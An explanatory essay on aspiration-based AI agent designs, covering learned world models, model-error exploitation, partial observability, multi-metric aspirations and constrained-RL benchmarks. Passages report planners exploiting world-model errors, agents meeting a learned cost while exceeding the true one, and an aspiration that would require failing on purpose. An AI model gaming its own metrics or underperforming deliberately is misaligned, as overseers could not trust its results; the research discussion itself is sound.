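An inaccurate model can still be good enough if its errors are mostly in states and actions that the policy rarely visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that weights each prediction error by how often the policy visits that state and action in the model. This makes it important to know which policies generated a model's training data.

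### Where learned world models get their data

The Dreamer family is one of two families of agents that have shaped research on learned world models. Dreamer agents compress each observation into a short list of numbers and learn to predict how this list changes after an action, what reward follows and whether the episode continues. They then train the policy on episodes generated by the model, a process researchers call imagination. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three recent designs that differ in how the model retains past information. All three train the model on sequences from a replay buffer.

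The agent fills this buffer with its own experience while it learns to maximize reward. Early episodes may be poor, but the data increasingly come from play that earns high returns.

MuZero, the other influential design, uses a model that predicts only rewards, values and the agent's own choice of actions, not observations. The agent uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. MuZero reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi this way, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes MuZero's training data as sequences from a "behavior policy", which again means the agent's own play.

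MuZero's approach is related to value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it gives the correct Bellman updates for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a simple model can be value-equivalent for a few policies even if it describes the world badly. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left. An aspiration-based agent needs a larger set than a maximizer because it must evaluate both of its reference policies.

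*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, whose world model learns instead from a fixed set of recorded play in the video game Minecraft. The policy then practices inside this model and never acts in the game during training. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The recordings don't come from the agent's own search for reward, but they cover only what the recorded players tried to do. The policy also maximizes a learned reward. Its training rule uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, which suits a maximizer but discards information that an aspiration-based agent needs.

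Some newer models, such as *LaLa-World* (2026), don't predict rewards. Instead, the agent plans toward an image of the desired situation. Such a model could work with any evaluation metric, but developers would have to add a way to measure that metric in the predicted states.

### Why the lower bound suffers most

If higher values of the metric give higher reward, a reward-seeking agent gradually stops taking the actions that the minimizing policy behind V− would take, so its data contain less and less information about the consequences of those actions.

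*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the evaluation error with one term for the model's error on its training data and another for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. If a reward-seeking policy collected the data, a minimizing policy may differ from it in almost every state, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for V−. By the earlier error formula, errors in V− matter most when the relative aspiration is low, for example when a user asks for a small dose of a drug.

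#### Evidence from MuZero

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this dependence on training data. The researchers trained 30 agents each on CartPole and a moon-landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In states that the agents visited, they compared the model's predicted return for every short sequence of actions with the actual return. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Errors also grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behavior, although the researchers measured at most ten steps.

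In a further experiment, MuZero planned without its policy network, which normally directs the search toward actions the agent favors. The search failed completely in the moon-landing task and Breakout. In CartPole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. One reason is that the policy network keeps the search among actions for which the model is more accurate. A search for the minimizing policy would have to consider other actions as well.

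#### Evidence from Pong

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied five agents with learned world models. After training, they froze each model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where returns range from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Return of the original policy | Return of the new policy |
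|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

An agent can therefore play well even though its world model is a poor simulator. Lu and colleagues also found this gap in games other than Pong. They repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and the new policies did worse in at least 22 games for each agent. The pattern is consistent, though the individual numbers are uncertain because they trained each original agent only once.

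The new policies were maximizers, so they may have failed because they had learned to exploit errors in the model. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by letting a policy that had learned in the real game play inside each frozen model. The ball disappeared, changed direction for no reason or passed through a paddle, although the original policies had produced consistent sequences in the same models. The outside policy had no opportunity to learn the models' weaknesses, so behaving differently from the original policies was enough to reveal them.

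Lu and colleagues suspect that these models work mainly for policies close to the current one and rely on constant correction with new data. Freezing the models earlier in training partly supported this, since two of the five agents clearly got worse but one did not. An aspiration-based planner would need the model to work for a wide range of policies, including untried ones.

#### When the lower end is easy

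None of these experiments measured V−, and some tasks may not have the problem. An untrained Pong agent loses most points, so the early data contain plenty of low returns. The problem is worse when reaching the lowest total takes skill. In chess, for example, a beginner loses often, but forcing a strong opponent to win takes careful play that a reward-seeking agent never practices.

#### Better data or a more modest bound

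The most direct remedy is to add the missing data. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) preloads DreamerV3's replay buffer with demonstrations before the agent acts, and one could add low-total episodes the same way. Collecting such episodes in the real world might be dangerous, because someone would have to deliberately drive the metric to its minimum.

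A safer option is to replace the true minimum with the value of a cautious default policy that already appears in the data. This works because the theorem holds for the values of any fixed reference policies. The agent would then have to reject aspirations below the default's value, but the values it relied on would be more accurate.

The model also needs updates as the agent's behavior changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits, and describes a system that retrains its simulator on the new policy's episodes. Every new aspiration changes an aspiration-based agent's policy, so training the model on episodes with many aspirations would cover more of what it has to predict.

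### Does an aspiration-based planner exploit model errors less?

A planner that maximizes inside an imperfect model tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. The paper proves that if the model and the real world do not give the same ranking of all policies, any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a reversal, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem, because that set is also rich enough.

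Large reversals are avoidable if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. With 0.001 of the probability misplaced and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's formula rules out reversals of more than 1 point up to an effective horizon of about 33 steps. (The effective horizon is 1 / (1 − γ), roughly how far ahead a discounting agent looks.)

An aspiration-based agent doesn't look for the policy with the highest predicted return, so it is less prone to choosing policies whose return its model overestimates. For example, suppose a robot can choose among ten errands. Its model correctly predicts that nine of them yield 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 apples, but wrongly predicts 20 apples for the tenth. A maximizer always picks the tenth errand, which actually yields none.

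Suppose the robot has an aspiration of 5 and picks its lower and upper actions at random from those that qualify. The faulty errand is one of five possible upper actions. Even when the robot picks it, the mixture gives the errand a probability of at most 1/4. The robot averages about 4.5 apples. If it preferred actions with predicted values near 5, it would rarely use the faulty errand.

This advantage disappears if the aspiration is too high. An aspiration of 10 looks feasible because the model's upper bound is 20, although the robot can't get more than 8. Only the faulty errand can then serve as the upper action, and the robot averages 2.8 apples. The model's full error enters the bounds because the agent computes them by maximizing and minimizing. Moderate reference policies would help here too.

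Safety criteria could reintroduce exploitation of model errors. An agent that searches for the policy with the lowest predicted disordering potential may find one whose effects the model underestimates. This is another reason for Dima and colleagues' advice to lean toward good scores instead of strictly optimizing them.

Neither kind of agent has the better worst-case guarantee in every case. Lobel and Parr show that a maximizer planning with an imperfect model can lose up to twice the simulation bound compared with the best policy, or 9.6 points in the 100-step example. The aspiration-based agent misses its target by at most 4.8 points. However, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that a maximizer loses nothing if the best option leads the second best by more than twice the prediction error. An aspiration-based agent has no such margin, because an error can shift its return even when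 it ranks every option correctly.

Neither He and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested an aspiration-based planner. He and colleagues found that a restrained search suffers less from model errors, which suggests that an aspiration-based planner might too, but their search was still designed to maximize. A direct test would give an aspiration-based planner and a maximizing planner the same learned model and measure how much each planner's actual return differs from its predicted return.

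### When the agent sees only part of its situation

Even with a perfect world model, an agent may not know which state it is in. For example, a household robot can't see whether a market across town is open. Researchers describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The world still has a state and transition probabilities, but the agent receives only observations, which may be consistent with several states.

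According to its website, SatisfIA works with both fully and partially observed environments, but Dima and colleagues' theorem assumes full observation. The theorem still applies if one treats the agent's whole history, all its observations and actions so far, as the state. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. From the prior and the history, it can calculate the probability of each next observation and the expected reward after each action.

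These probabilities depend only on the history and the action, so the histories are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. No history can recur, because the history gets longer at every step. If there are finitely many actions and observations and the episode has a fixed maximum length, the process is also finite. The original proof then applies unchanged, and the expected return equals the aspiration, provided the prior is correct and the aspiration is feasible for an agent that knows only its history.

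The rescaling rule has an advantage here because it uses only the expected reward, so the agent never has to observe the actual reward. For example, a robot that collects apples in a closed box can use this rule without counting the apples, but it would have to count them to use the subtraction rule.

#### Two markets

Suppose exactly one of two markets is open today, each with probability 1/2, and the robot doesn't know which. It can make one trip, which yields 10 apples if the market is open and none if it is closed. It could also first give one apple to a neighbor who knows which market is open. What the robot can achieve depends on what it knows:

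| What the robot knows when it leaves | Expected apples it can aim for |
|---|---|
| Which market is open | 0 to 10 |
| Nothing about today | exactly 5 |
| The neighbor's answer, for one apple | −1 to 9 |
| The answer of a neighbor who is right 80% of the time, for one apple | 1 to 7 |

Without information, a trip to either market yields 5 apples on average, and so does choosing between them at random. With the reliable neighbor's answer, the robot can achieve any average from 0 to 10 apples, minus the one it gave away. If the neighbor is right only 80 percent of the time, the market the neighbor names yields 8 apples on average and the other yields 2, again minus the one given away.

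An agent that ignores its uncertainty can miss its aspiration. Suppose the robot acts as if the north market were certainly open. It then calculates an interval from 0 to 10 and accepts an aspiration of 8, which it tries to meet by going north with probability 0.8 and south with probability 0.2. Both trips actually yield 5 apples on average, so the robot gets an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 apples, and it would get the same average with any other aspiration.

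A designer could make the same mistake in a less obvious way by training the bounds in a simulator that shows the network the hidden state. In the market example, the best trip yields 10 whether the north or the south market is open. Averaging over the two cases gives an upper bound of 10, but only a robot that knows which market is open can reach it.

#### Paying for information

If a robot calculates its intervals correctly and has an aspiration of 8, it will ask the neighbor, because neither trip has an interval that contains 8. The interval for asking is −1 to 9, so the relative aspiration is λ = (8 + 1) / 10 = 0.9. Once the robot knows which market is open, its interval is 0 to 10 and its new aspiration is 9. It goes to the open market with probability 0.9, which yields 9 apples on average, or 8 after subtracting the one it paid.

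The algorithm therefore gathers information without a special rule for curiosity. But with an aspiration of 5, the robot doesn't need to ask, since either trip already yields 5 on average. A maximizer would always ask, because asking yields 9 instead of 5.

This indifference gives an agent with a modest aspiration less reason to search people's homes or read their messages to make its predictions more precise. However, the agent may also fail to check something that matters for safety but doesn't affect the metric. A designer who wants it to check such things first would have to include checking in the criteria for choosing actions.

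#### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the north market is open on 70 percent of days, but the robot assumes 50 percent. The robot has an aspiration of 5 apples and no information. It averages 7 apples if it always goes north and 3 if it always goes south. If it tosses a coin to choose, it averages 5 and meets its aspiration despite the wrong prior.

The robot with an aspiration of 8 still gets 8. It asks the neighbor, and its new aspiration is 9 whichever market is open, so the prior no longer matters. This works because the two hidden states have the same interval once the robot can tell them apart. If the south market sold only 4 apples, a wrong prior would cause an error even after asking.

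Even a reasonable prior guarantees an average only over the situations it describes. Suppose one of the markets has closed for good and the robot starts each week with the same prior. If it always goes north, the household gets either 10 apples every week or none. The average over these two cases is five, but the household never gets five apples in any week. A robot that remembers earlier weeks would learn which market had closed after one trip.

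### From histories to summaries

Histories quickly become too numerous to list. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a million after 10 steps and over a trillion after 20.

However, many histories are equivalent. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed. Suppose the robot asks two independent neighbors, each right 80 percent of the time. If both name the north market, the probability that it is open rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. If they disagree, it stays at 50 percent, regardless of the order of their answers. Two histories that lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left also have the same feasibility interval, so the agent can treat them as one state.

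*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that one can turn every POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, meaning probability distributions over the hidden states. But these probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, and a large world has far too many hidden states to keep a probability for each. One can group similar beliefs, as Lobel and Parr mention, though this introduces another model error of the kind their lemma bounds.

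#### Recurrent networks

Deep learning agents usually learn a summary instead of calculating a belief. A recurrent network stores this summary as a list of numbers, which it updates after each action and observation. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes DreamerV3's state as having a recurrent part of this kind and a random part. During training, the network infers the random part from the current observation. When it imagines future steps, it has no observation, so it samples the random part from its own prediction.

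The random part matters because information gathering has uncertain results. Before the robot asks, its model should predict two possible answers, each leading to a different belief. MuZero's original model predicts only one next state for each action, and He et al. tested it only in deterministic, fully observed tasks, which its developers designed it for. A planner that predicts a single average answer can't plan what to do after each of the two possible answers.

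A learned summary may not contain everything the bounds depend on. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct observations and predict rewards, so it may lose a detail that rarely helped with either in the training data. Suppose the neighbor's answer disappears from the summary during a long walk. The robot then has an aspiration of 9 when it chooses a market, but only 5 is feasible. After subtracting the apple it paid, it ends up with 4 on average, less than if it had never asked.

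Better memory reduces this risk. Some newer world models replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back at the stored history directly. One can also estimate the bounds by running the reference policies with the same limited memory the agent will have. If the robot usually forgets the answer, those runs will show that it can't reach 8, so the robot can reject the aspiration before setting out.

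#### Remembering the aspiration

A belief describes the world, not the user's request. Suppose two robots have aspirations of 8 and 2, and the neighbor tells both that the north market is open. Their beliefs are now identical, but their new aspirations are 9 and 3. The first should go north with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3.

Dima and colleagues give the policy a memory because each robot must remember its current aspiration, as the original one is no longer correct. If the first robot returned to its original aspiration of 8 after asking, it would go north with probability 0.8 and end up with 7 apples on average, one too few.

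This memory isn't strictly necessary in a fully observed world. Dima and colleagues cite a result that every policy with memory has a counterpart without memory that visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often, and so has the same expected return. But calculating that counterpart for the whole episode, and recalculating it for each new aspiration, is much harder than carrying one number from step to step.

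With neural networks, the policy should receive the aspiration as a separate input, since a summary trained only to predict observations need not contain it. The world model should not receive it. If most training episodes met their aspirations, a model that receives the aspiration could learn to predict a return of 8 whenever the aspiration is 8, regardless of what the agent does, and every plan would appear to succeed. Hafner and colleagues guard against this problem in Dreamer 4, where the policy receives a description of the task but the network's predictions of the future can depend only on the actions.

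## Several metrics at once

So far, the shopping robot has only had to bring home the right number of apples. SatisfIA's post *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* uses shopping as its example of a task with two evaluation metrics, namely the number of apples to buy and the maximum amount to spend.

With several metrics, the aspiration is a set of acceptable combinations. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most one euro each. The agent tries to bring the expected totals, taken together, into this set. It does not add the metrics into a single score, so nobody has to decide how many euros an apple is worth. The set must be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two combinations in it.

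The feasibility of several metrics has to be considered jointly, because separate intervals can include combinations the robot cannot reach. Suppose the robot is at the market and can buy nothing, six apples at a cheap stall for €3, or six apples at an expensive stall for €9. The averages it can reach form a triangle with these three options as its corners. Separate intervals of 0 to 6 apples and €0 to €9 would also include getting six apples for free, which is impossible.

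### From an interval to a simplex

In larger tasks, the feasibility set can have very many corners. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simplex, a shape with d + 1 corners for d metrics (an interval for one metric, a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner lists the expected totals of one reference policy. They prove that for every feasible aspiration there are d + 1 reference policies, without memory or randomness, whose simplex contains at least one acceptable combination of expected totals. The simplex is usually smaller than the feasibility set, so a different aspiration may need different reference policies.

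The agent describes an action's aspiration by its position between the corners. It finds weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, so that

e(s, a) = w₁ · Q₁(s, a) + w₂ · Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q₁(s, a) lists the totals to expect from action a if the agent then follows the first reference policy. After the agent sees the next state, it applies the same weights to that state's corners:

e(s′) = w₁ · V₁(s′) + w₂ · V₂(s′) + …

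With one metric, the two weights are 1 − λ and λ, which gives the rescaling rule. The proof carries over to several metrics because the agent fixes the weights before it sees the outcome and the Bellman equation holds for each corner.

For example, the robot might take a bus that costs €1 and gets to the market in time with probability 2/3. Its three reference policies differ in what they do there:

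| Reference policy | Expected totals on boarding the bus | Further totals at the market |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 apples, €1 | 0 apples, €0 |
| Buy at the cheap stall | 4 apples, €3 | 6 apples, €3 |
| Buy at the expensive stall | 4 apples, €7 | 6 apples, €9 |

Suppose the aspiration is 3 apples for €3, including the fare. The weights are then 1/4, 5/8 and 1/8. If the bus is on time, the new aspiration is 4.5 apples for €3. If it is late, the new aspiration is 0 apples for €0. The average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples, and the average total cost, including the €1 fare, is €1 + 2/3 × €3 = €3.

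If the aspiration is a larger set, the agent passes on its center in this way, moves a copy of the set with the center, and shrinks the copy until it fits into the next state's simplex. The agent could instead cut off the parts outside the simplex, which would leave more room for later choices. But each cut can add up to d + 1 new sides, so the shape may become very complicated.

### Mixing more than two actions

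With one metric, the agent mixes a lower and a higher action. With d metrics, it mixes up to d + 2:

1. It picks one action freely, for example by a safety criterion.
2. For each corner of the state's simplex, it draws a line from the center of the aspiration to that corner and picks an action whose own simplex touches the line.
3. It gives each of these actions a copy of the state's aspiration, moved and shrunk to fit into the action's simplex.
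4. It calculates probabilities that keep the average of these copies within the state's aspiration and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.

Dima and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist. The corners surround the aspiration, so moves toward different corners can cancel out.

Suppose the robot arrives at the market with its aspiration of 4.5 apples for €3, and a third stall sells a small bag of three apples for €2. If a safety criterion favors the small bag, the robot can buy it with probability 1/2, go to the cheap stall with probability 5/12, and go to the expensive one with probability 1/12. It can't buy the small bag more often, because it would then have to average more than six apples the rest of the time.

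### What it costs to find the corners

Before the first episode, the agent needs reference policies whose simplex encloses a point of the aspiration. Dima and colleagues propose a search that first looks for a policy whose totals lie in a random direction from the aspiration. It then looks on the side opposite the policies found so far until d + 1 of them enclose the point. Each attempt requires one pass through the whole world model or, if the agent has to learn, one training run.

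Dima and colleagues show that with d metrics, the search would take 2d + 1 passes on average if the policies' totals lay in uniformly random directions from the aspiration. That is 5 passes for two metrics and 17 for eight. They only conjecture that the number of passes in their actual search grows in proportion to d. They support this with 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, in which the average was always below 2d + 1.

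The simulated worlds had ten steps with two actions each. Dima and colleagues consider this a kind of worst case because so few actions give the search little control over direction. The test was easy in another respect, because each metric changed by a random amount between 0 and 1 per step, so the aspiration of 5 was about what random behavior would yield. An aspiration near the edge of the feasibility set may need more passes, since most policies' totals would lie on one side of it.

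Dima and colleagues prove that if the aspiration is a simplex, the time to choose an action grows at most in proportion to the number of actions and to d⁴, where d is the number of metrics, for a given numerical precision. Choosing an action with four metrics could therefore take 16 times as long as with two.

#### An alternative that measures its own results

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) solves the same problem without feasibility sets. In each round of training, its algorithm gives every metric a positive or negative weight, based on how the results so far miss the target. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then finds a policy that does well on the weighted sum, and the algorithm runs this policy to measure its average total for each metric. The final agent picks one of these policies at random at the start of each episode.

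They prove that the distance between the expected totals and the target set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, apart from errors in learning and measurement that do not go away. Getting within a distance of ε may therefore take on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so reducing the distance to a tenth can take a hundred times as many rounds.

Dima and colleagues argue that their approach might take much less computation on average, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. 1/ε² is a proven upper limit that allows for imperfect learning, while 2d + 1 is an average that depends on an assumption and counts passes that find exact values. If networks learned the corners, some error would remain after the last pass. Miryoosefi and colleagues' method can also reduce training by reusing earlier policies. In a small grid where a rover had to avoid rocks, their agent met its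 crash limit and minimum reward after about 8,000 steps.

Their method corrects itself using what its policies actually achieve, so it does not depend on accurate value estimates. Its drawback is that it commits to one policy for the whole episode, like the crude policy that either maximizes or minimizes throughout.

### When networks estimate the corners

If the corners come from a neural network, each has its own Bellman residual, with one entry per metric. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

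expected totals − e = expected sum over all steps of [w₁ · b₁ + w₂ · b₂ + …],

where b₁ is the first corner's residual. Like the one-metric formula, this is a derivation and not a published theorem, and it holds under the same conditions.

The formula holds for each metric separately. A robot that believes both stalls sell seven apples instead of six brings home 3.86 apples on average instead of 4.5, but it still spends €3 if its price estimates are correct. While the aspiration stays inside the simplex, no weight is negative, so no step can add more error to a metric than the largest residual among the corners.

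Estimation errors can more easily put an aspiration outside the simplex when the simplex is thin. Suppose one stall sells ten apples for €5.00 and another sells them for €5.20. If the robot aims for an average of five apples, it can achieve any average cost from €2.50 to €2.60. If its network overestimates both prices by 12 cents, it calculates a range from €2.56 to €2.66. An aspiration of five apples for €2.55 is then feasible but lies outside the estimated triangle. The resulting weights are 0.50 for buying nothing, 0.55 for the cheaper stall and −0.05 for the more expensive one, so the robot can't use them as probabilities.

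The robot could move its aspiration to the edge of the triangle, which here adds only a cent to the error. If it kept the negative weight instead, the limit on the error per step would no longer hold. Further outside the triangle, the weights can become large and multiply the residuals.

Thin simplices are probably common, because many metrics are closely linked. If apples had a single fixed price, the triangle would collapse into a line. Dima and colleagues assume that the simplex doesn't collapse, which they expect to be true if there are enough actions with enough different consequences.

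A thin simplex also creates a problem that doesn't exist with one metric. In the second step of the mixing procedure, the agent needs an action whose simplex touches the line to a given corner. With exact values, the reference policy's action always qualifies, but if separate networks estimate the values of states and actions, the line can pass just beside that action's simplex. A programmer can prevent this by copying the state's corner from the estimate for the reference policy's action.

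### What safety criteria need to know

The freely picked action is where safety criteria come in, but some of these need more information than the corners provide. Dima and colleagues' formula for disordering potential shows why. H is 0 at the end of the episode, and before that:

H(s, a) = expected value of [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log of the sum of exp(H(s, a)) over all actions a

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose one action has only one possible outcome, another has eight equally likely ones, and the episode ends after either action. Then H(s, a) is 0 for the first and log 8 for the second, so H(s) is log(1 + 8) = log 9. The agent could make the future as unpredictable as a draw from nine equally likely outcomes.

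A model-free agent, which learns from experience without a world model, can estimate the expected number of apples by averaging over many trips. It can't estimate H this way, because a trip shows what happened but not how probable it was. In a small world, the agent could count how often each outcome occurs, but this doesn't work with camera images because almost no state occurs twice.

Dima and colleagues note that some safety criteria need transition probabilities, especially those based on information theory, but they do not list them. Their formulas suggest the following:

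| Criterion | What the agent needs besides the corners |
|---|---|
| Keep an action's aspiration close to the state's | Nothing |
| Low variance of the totals | Another round of training, on the agent's own behavior |
| Little deviation from a default policy | The same, and the default policy's action probabilities |
| Low disordering potential | The transition probabilities |

A learned world model that predicts probabilities could supply the missing information, but the most disordering policy probably consists mostly of behavior that is rare in the model's data.

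### Evidence from constrained deep reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning provides the closest large body of evidence on how well agents meet such goals after training. There, an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, called the cost, within a limit. Like an aspiration, the limit applies to an average. If more reward requires more cost, the best policy raises the cost to the limit, so the limit acts much like a target.

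#### A price for breaking the limit

Most of these methods use a Lagrange multiplier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violating the limit. The agent maximizes its reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The training program raises the multiplier when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. With several limits, each has its own multiplier, as in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test tasks about power systems.

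The Lagrange multiplier often reacts too late. While it is low, the agent learns to exceed the limit. The multiplier then rises until the agent has changed its behavior, and by then it may be too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings by making the multiplier also depend on the current violation and on how fast the constrained metric is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the instability a broadly recognized challenge, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another way to control the multiplier.

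#### How close trained agents come

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven methods that take costs into account on eight simulated robot tasks with three levels of difficulty. The cost might count collisions or moments above a speed limit, and the limit was always 25 per episode. They trained ten agents per method for 500 million steps and evaluated each over 128 episodes. The table shows average costs at the middle level for an agent that ignores the limit, one with the standard price, and one with the price rule of Stooke and colleagues:

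| Task | No limit | Standard price | Stooke and colleagues' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 97.3 | 7.3 | 25.3 |
| Reach with an arm | 74.1 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Push a block | 368.1 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Circle a point | 98.8 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Walk below a speed limit | 1,244.7 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 52.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Walk with some legs raised | 59.1 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Walk around hazards | 21.8 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

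In the first four tasks, seven of the eight costs are within 1.5 of the limit. Tomilin and colleagues count any cost of 25 or more as unsafe, so by their measure the standard price was safe in all eight tasks and the other rule in only four. The ranking would be different for an agent that should hit 25, because the standard price misses by 17.7 in the first task, while the other rule's four violations are all small.

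The low costs in the walking tasks don't show that the agents couldn't reach 25, since nothing required them to. Around hazards, even the agent without a limit stayed below 25. The averages combine ten agents, so individual agents may have missed by more.

When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings for the goal and block tasks at the easiest level, both penalty rules kept cost within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration, although the reward in the block task ranged from about 4 to 81. The standard penalty rule also adapted to limits of 15 and 35. But agents often exceeded the limit during training, and the limit was harder to meet with camera images than with direct measurements of the robot's state.

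Other results are less favorable. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an earlier set of tasks, found average costs within the limit when robots had to control their speed, but large swings in highly random navigation tasks. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that agents with a price stayed above the limit, though it uses them as a comparison for a competing method.

A learned world model doesn't necessarily prevent violations either. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents jointly controlled a simulated robot and trained with such a model, again with a limit of 25. On one four-legged robot task, they exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps and then returned below it. With a tighter limit, they failed on both four-legged tasks within a million steps but succeeded on a two-legged one.

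#### Seeing the remaining budget is not enough

PPOSauté, one of the methods in *CRAX*, resembles the subtraction rule. Its network takes the remaining cost budget as an input, and the agent receives a penalty once it has used up the budget. The agent stayed within the limit in only a quarter of all tasks and levels. In the easiest version of the goal task, its average cost was 94.0, almost as high as that of the agent without a limit. Making the penalty 20 times as large reduced the cost to 12.2 but made the reward negative.

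DηN did much better in Pong with similar information. One likely reason is that its objective was the distance from the target, whereas PPOSauté weighs a fixed penalty against reward. DηN could also make up for an early surplus by letting the opponent score, but costs in *CRAX* never go down.

#### Correct measurements of the wrong quantity

In all these tests, the agent gets the true cost from the simulator. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), agents had to learn the cost from human preferences, and one met the limit according to its learned cost but exceeded it in true cost. An aspiration-based agent with a learned evaluation metric could fail in the same way, even with perfect corners.

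#### Correcting the aspiration from outside

A penalty weight works without accurate value estimates because the training program adjusts it according to measured costs. SatisfIA's algorithm has no such feedback, but a designer could add it by running the agent, measuring its average totals and changing the aspiration to offset any difference from the target.

The robot that overestimated the bus's chance at 0.9 brought home 2.59 apples instead of 3.5. If the household asked for about 4.73 apples, the robot would aim for 5.25 at the market and bring home 3.5 on average. With several metrics, the designer would have to correct each total, and the corrected aspiration would still have to lie inside the estimated simplex. The designer would also have to change the correction whenever the error changed, for example when traffic got worse.

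## What a language-model agent would have to supply

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes text, the program carries out any tool calls in it, such as a web search or an email, and the results become part of the text that the model reads next. SatisfIA's theorem doesn't depend on how an agent comes up with its actions, so a language model could propose them. But the agent would also have to supply everything else the algorithm uses:

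| What the algorithm needs | Where a language-model agent could get it |
|---|---|
| States that never recur | The text so far, with a cap on its length |
| An evaluation metric | A count that the program keeps outside the model |
| Candidate actions | Several tool calls sampled from the model |
| An upper bound | The expected return if the trained model carries on as usual |
| A lower bound | The expected return if the agent stops |
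| A memory for the aspiration | A variable in the program |
| A random choice with exact probabilities | A random number generator in the program |

The last two take a few lines of ordinary code. One could also write the target into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, but the theorem would not cover such an agent.

### States and metrics

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The text only gets longer, so no state can recur. Developers also cap episode length. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents with a limit of 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Since the vocabulary is also finite, the theorem's requirement of a finite world without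 cycles holds automatically.

Tools complicate this, because files and websites have states that the text may not show. The text is then a history, and the theorem still applies to it if the agent's probabilities are correct. Some programs shorten old text to save space, which could reproduce an earlier text or delete a detail that the bounds depend on. A turn counter would prevent only the first of these problems.

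There are still far too many possible texts for exact calculation, so the agent has to estimate its bounds.

The metric is easy to supply when the task involves something countable, such as money spent, messages sent or records collected. The program should take the count from receipts or logs rather than from the model's report of what it did.

Most training of language-model agents uses a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This reward is countable, but an intermediate aspiration makes little sense for it, because an agent that aims for a success rate of 0.8 when it could reach 0.95 has to fail on purpose in some episodes. It would be better to set the aspiration for another metric, such as cost, and treat success as a second metric with a target range that extends to the highest feasible value.

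Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no natural metric. A second model could grade the letter from 0 to 10, but it is unclear why anyone would want an average grade of 7 when 8 is possible. A learned grade can also be wrong, like the learned costs that let agents exceed their true limit. An aspiration could still govern the letter's length or the number of drafts, but neither measures how good the letter is.

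### Why many language models come without value estimates

For years, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected. The expected result comes from a second network, called a critic or value network, which is trained to predict the final reward from the text so far.

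Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores a model's attempts without a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, whether or not that token helped.

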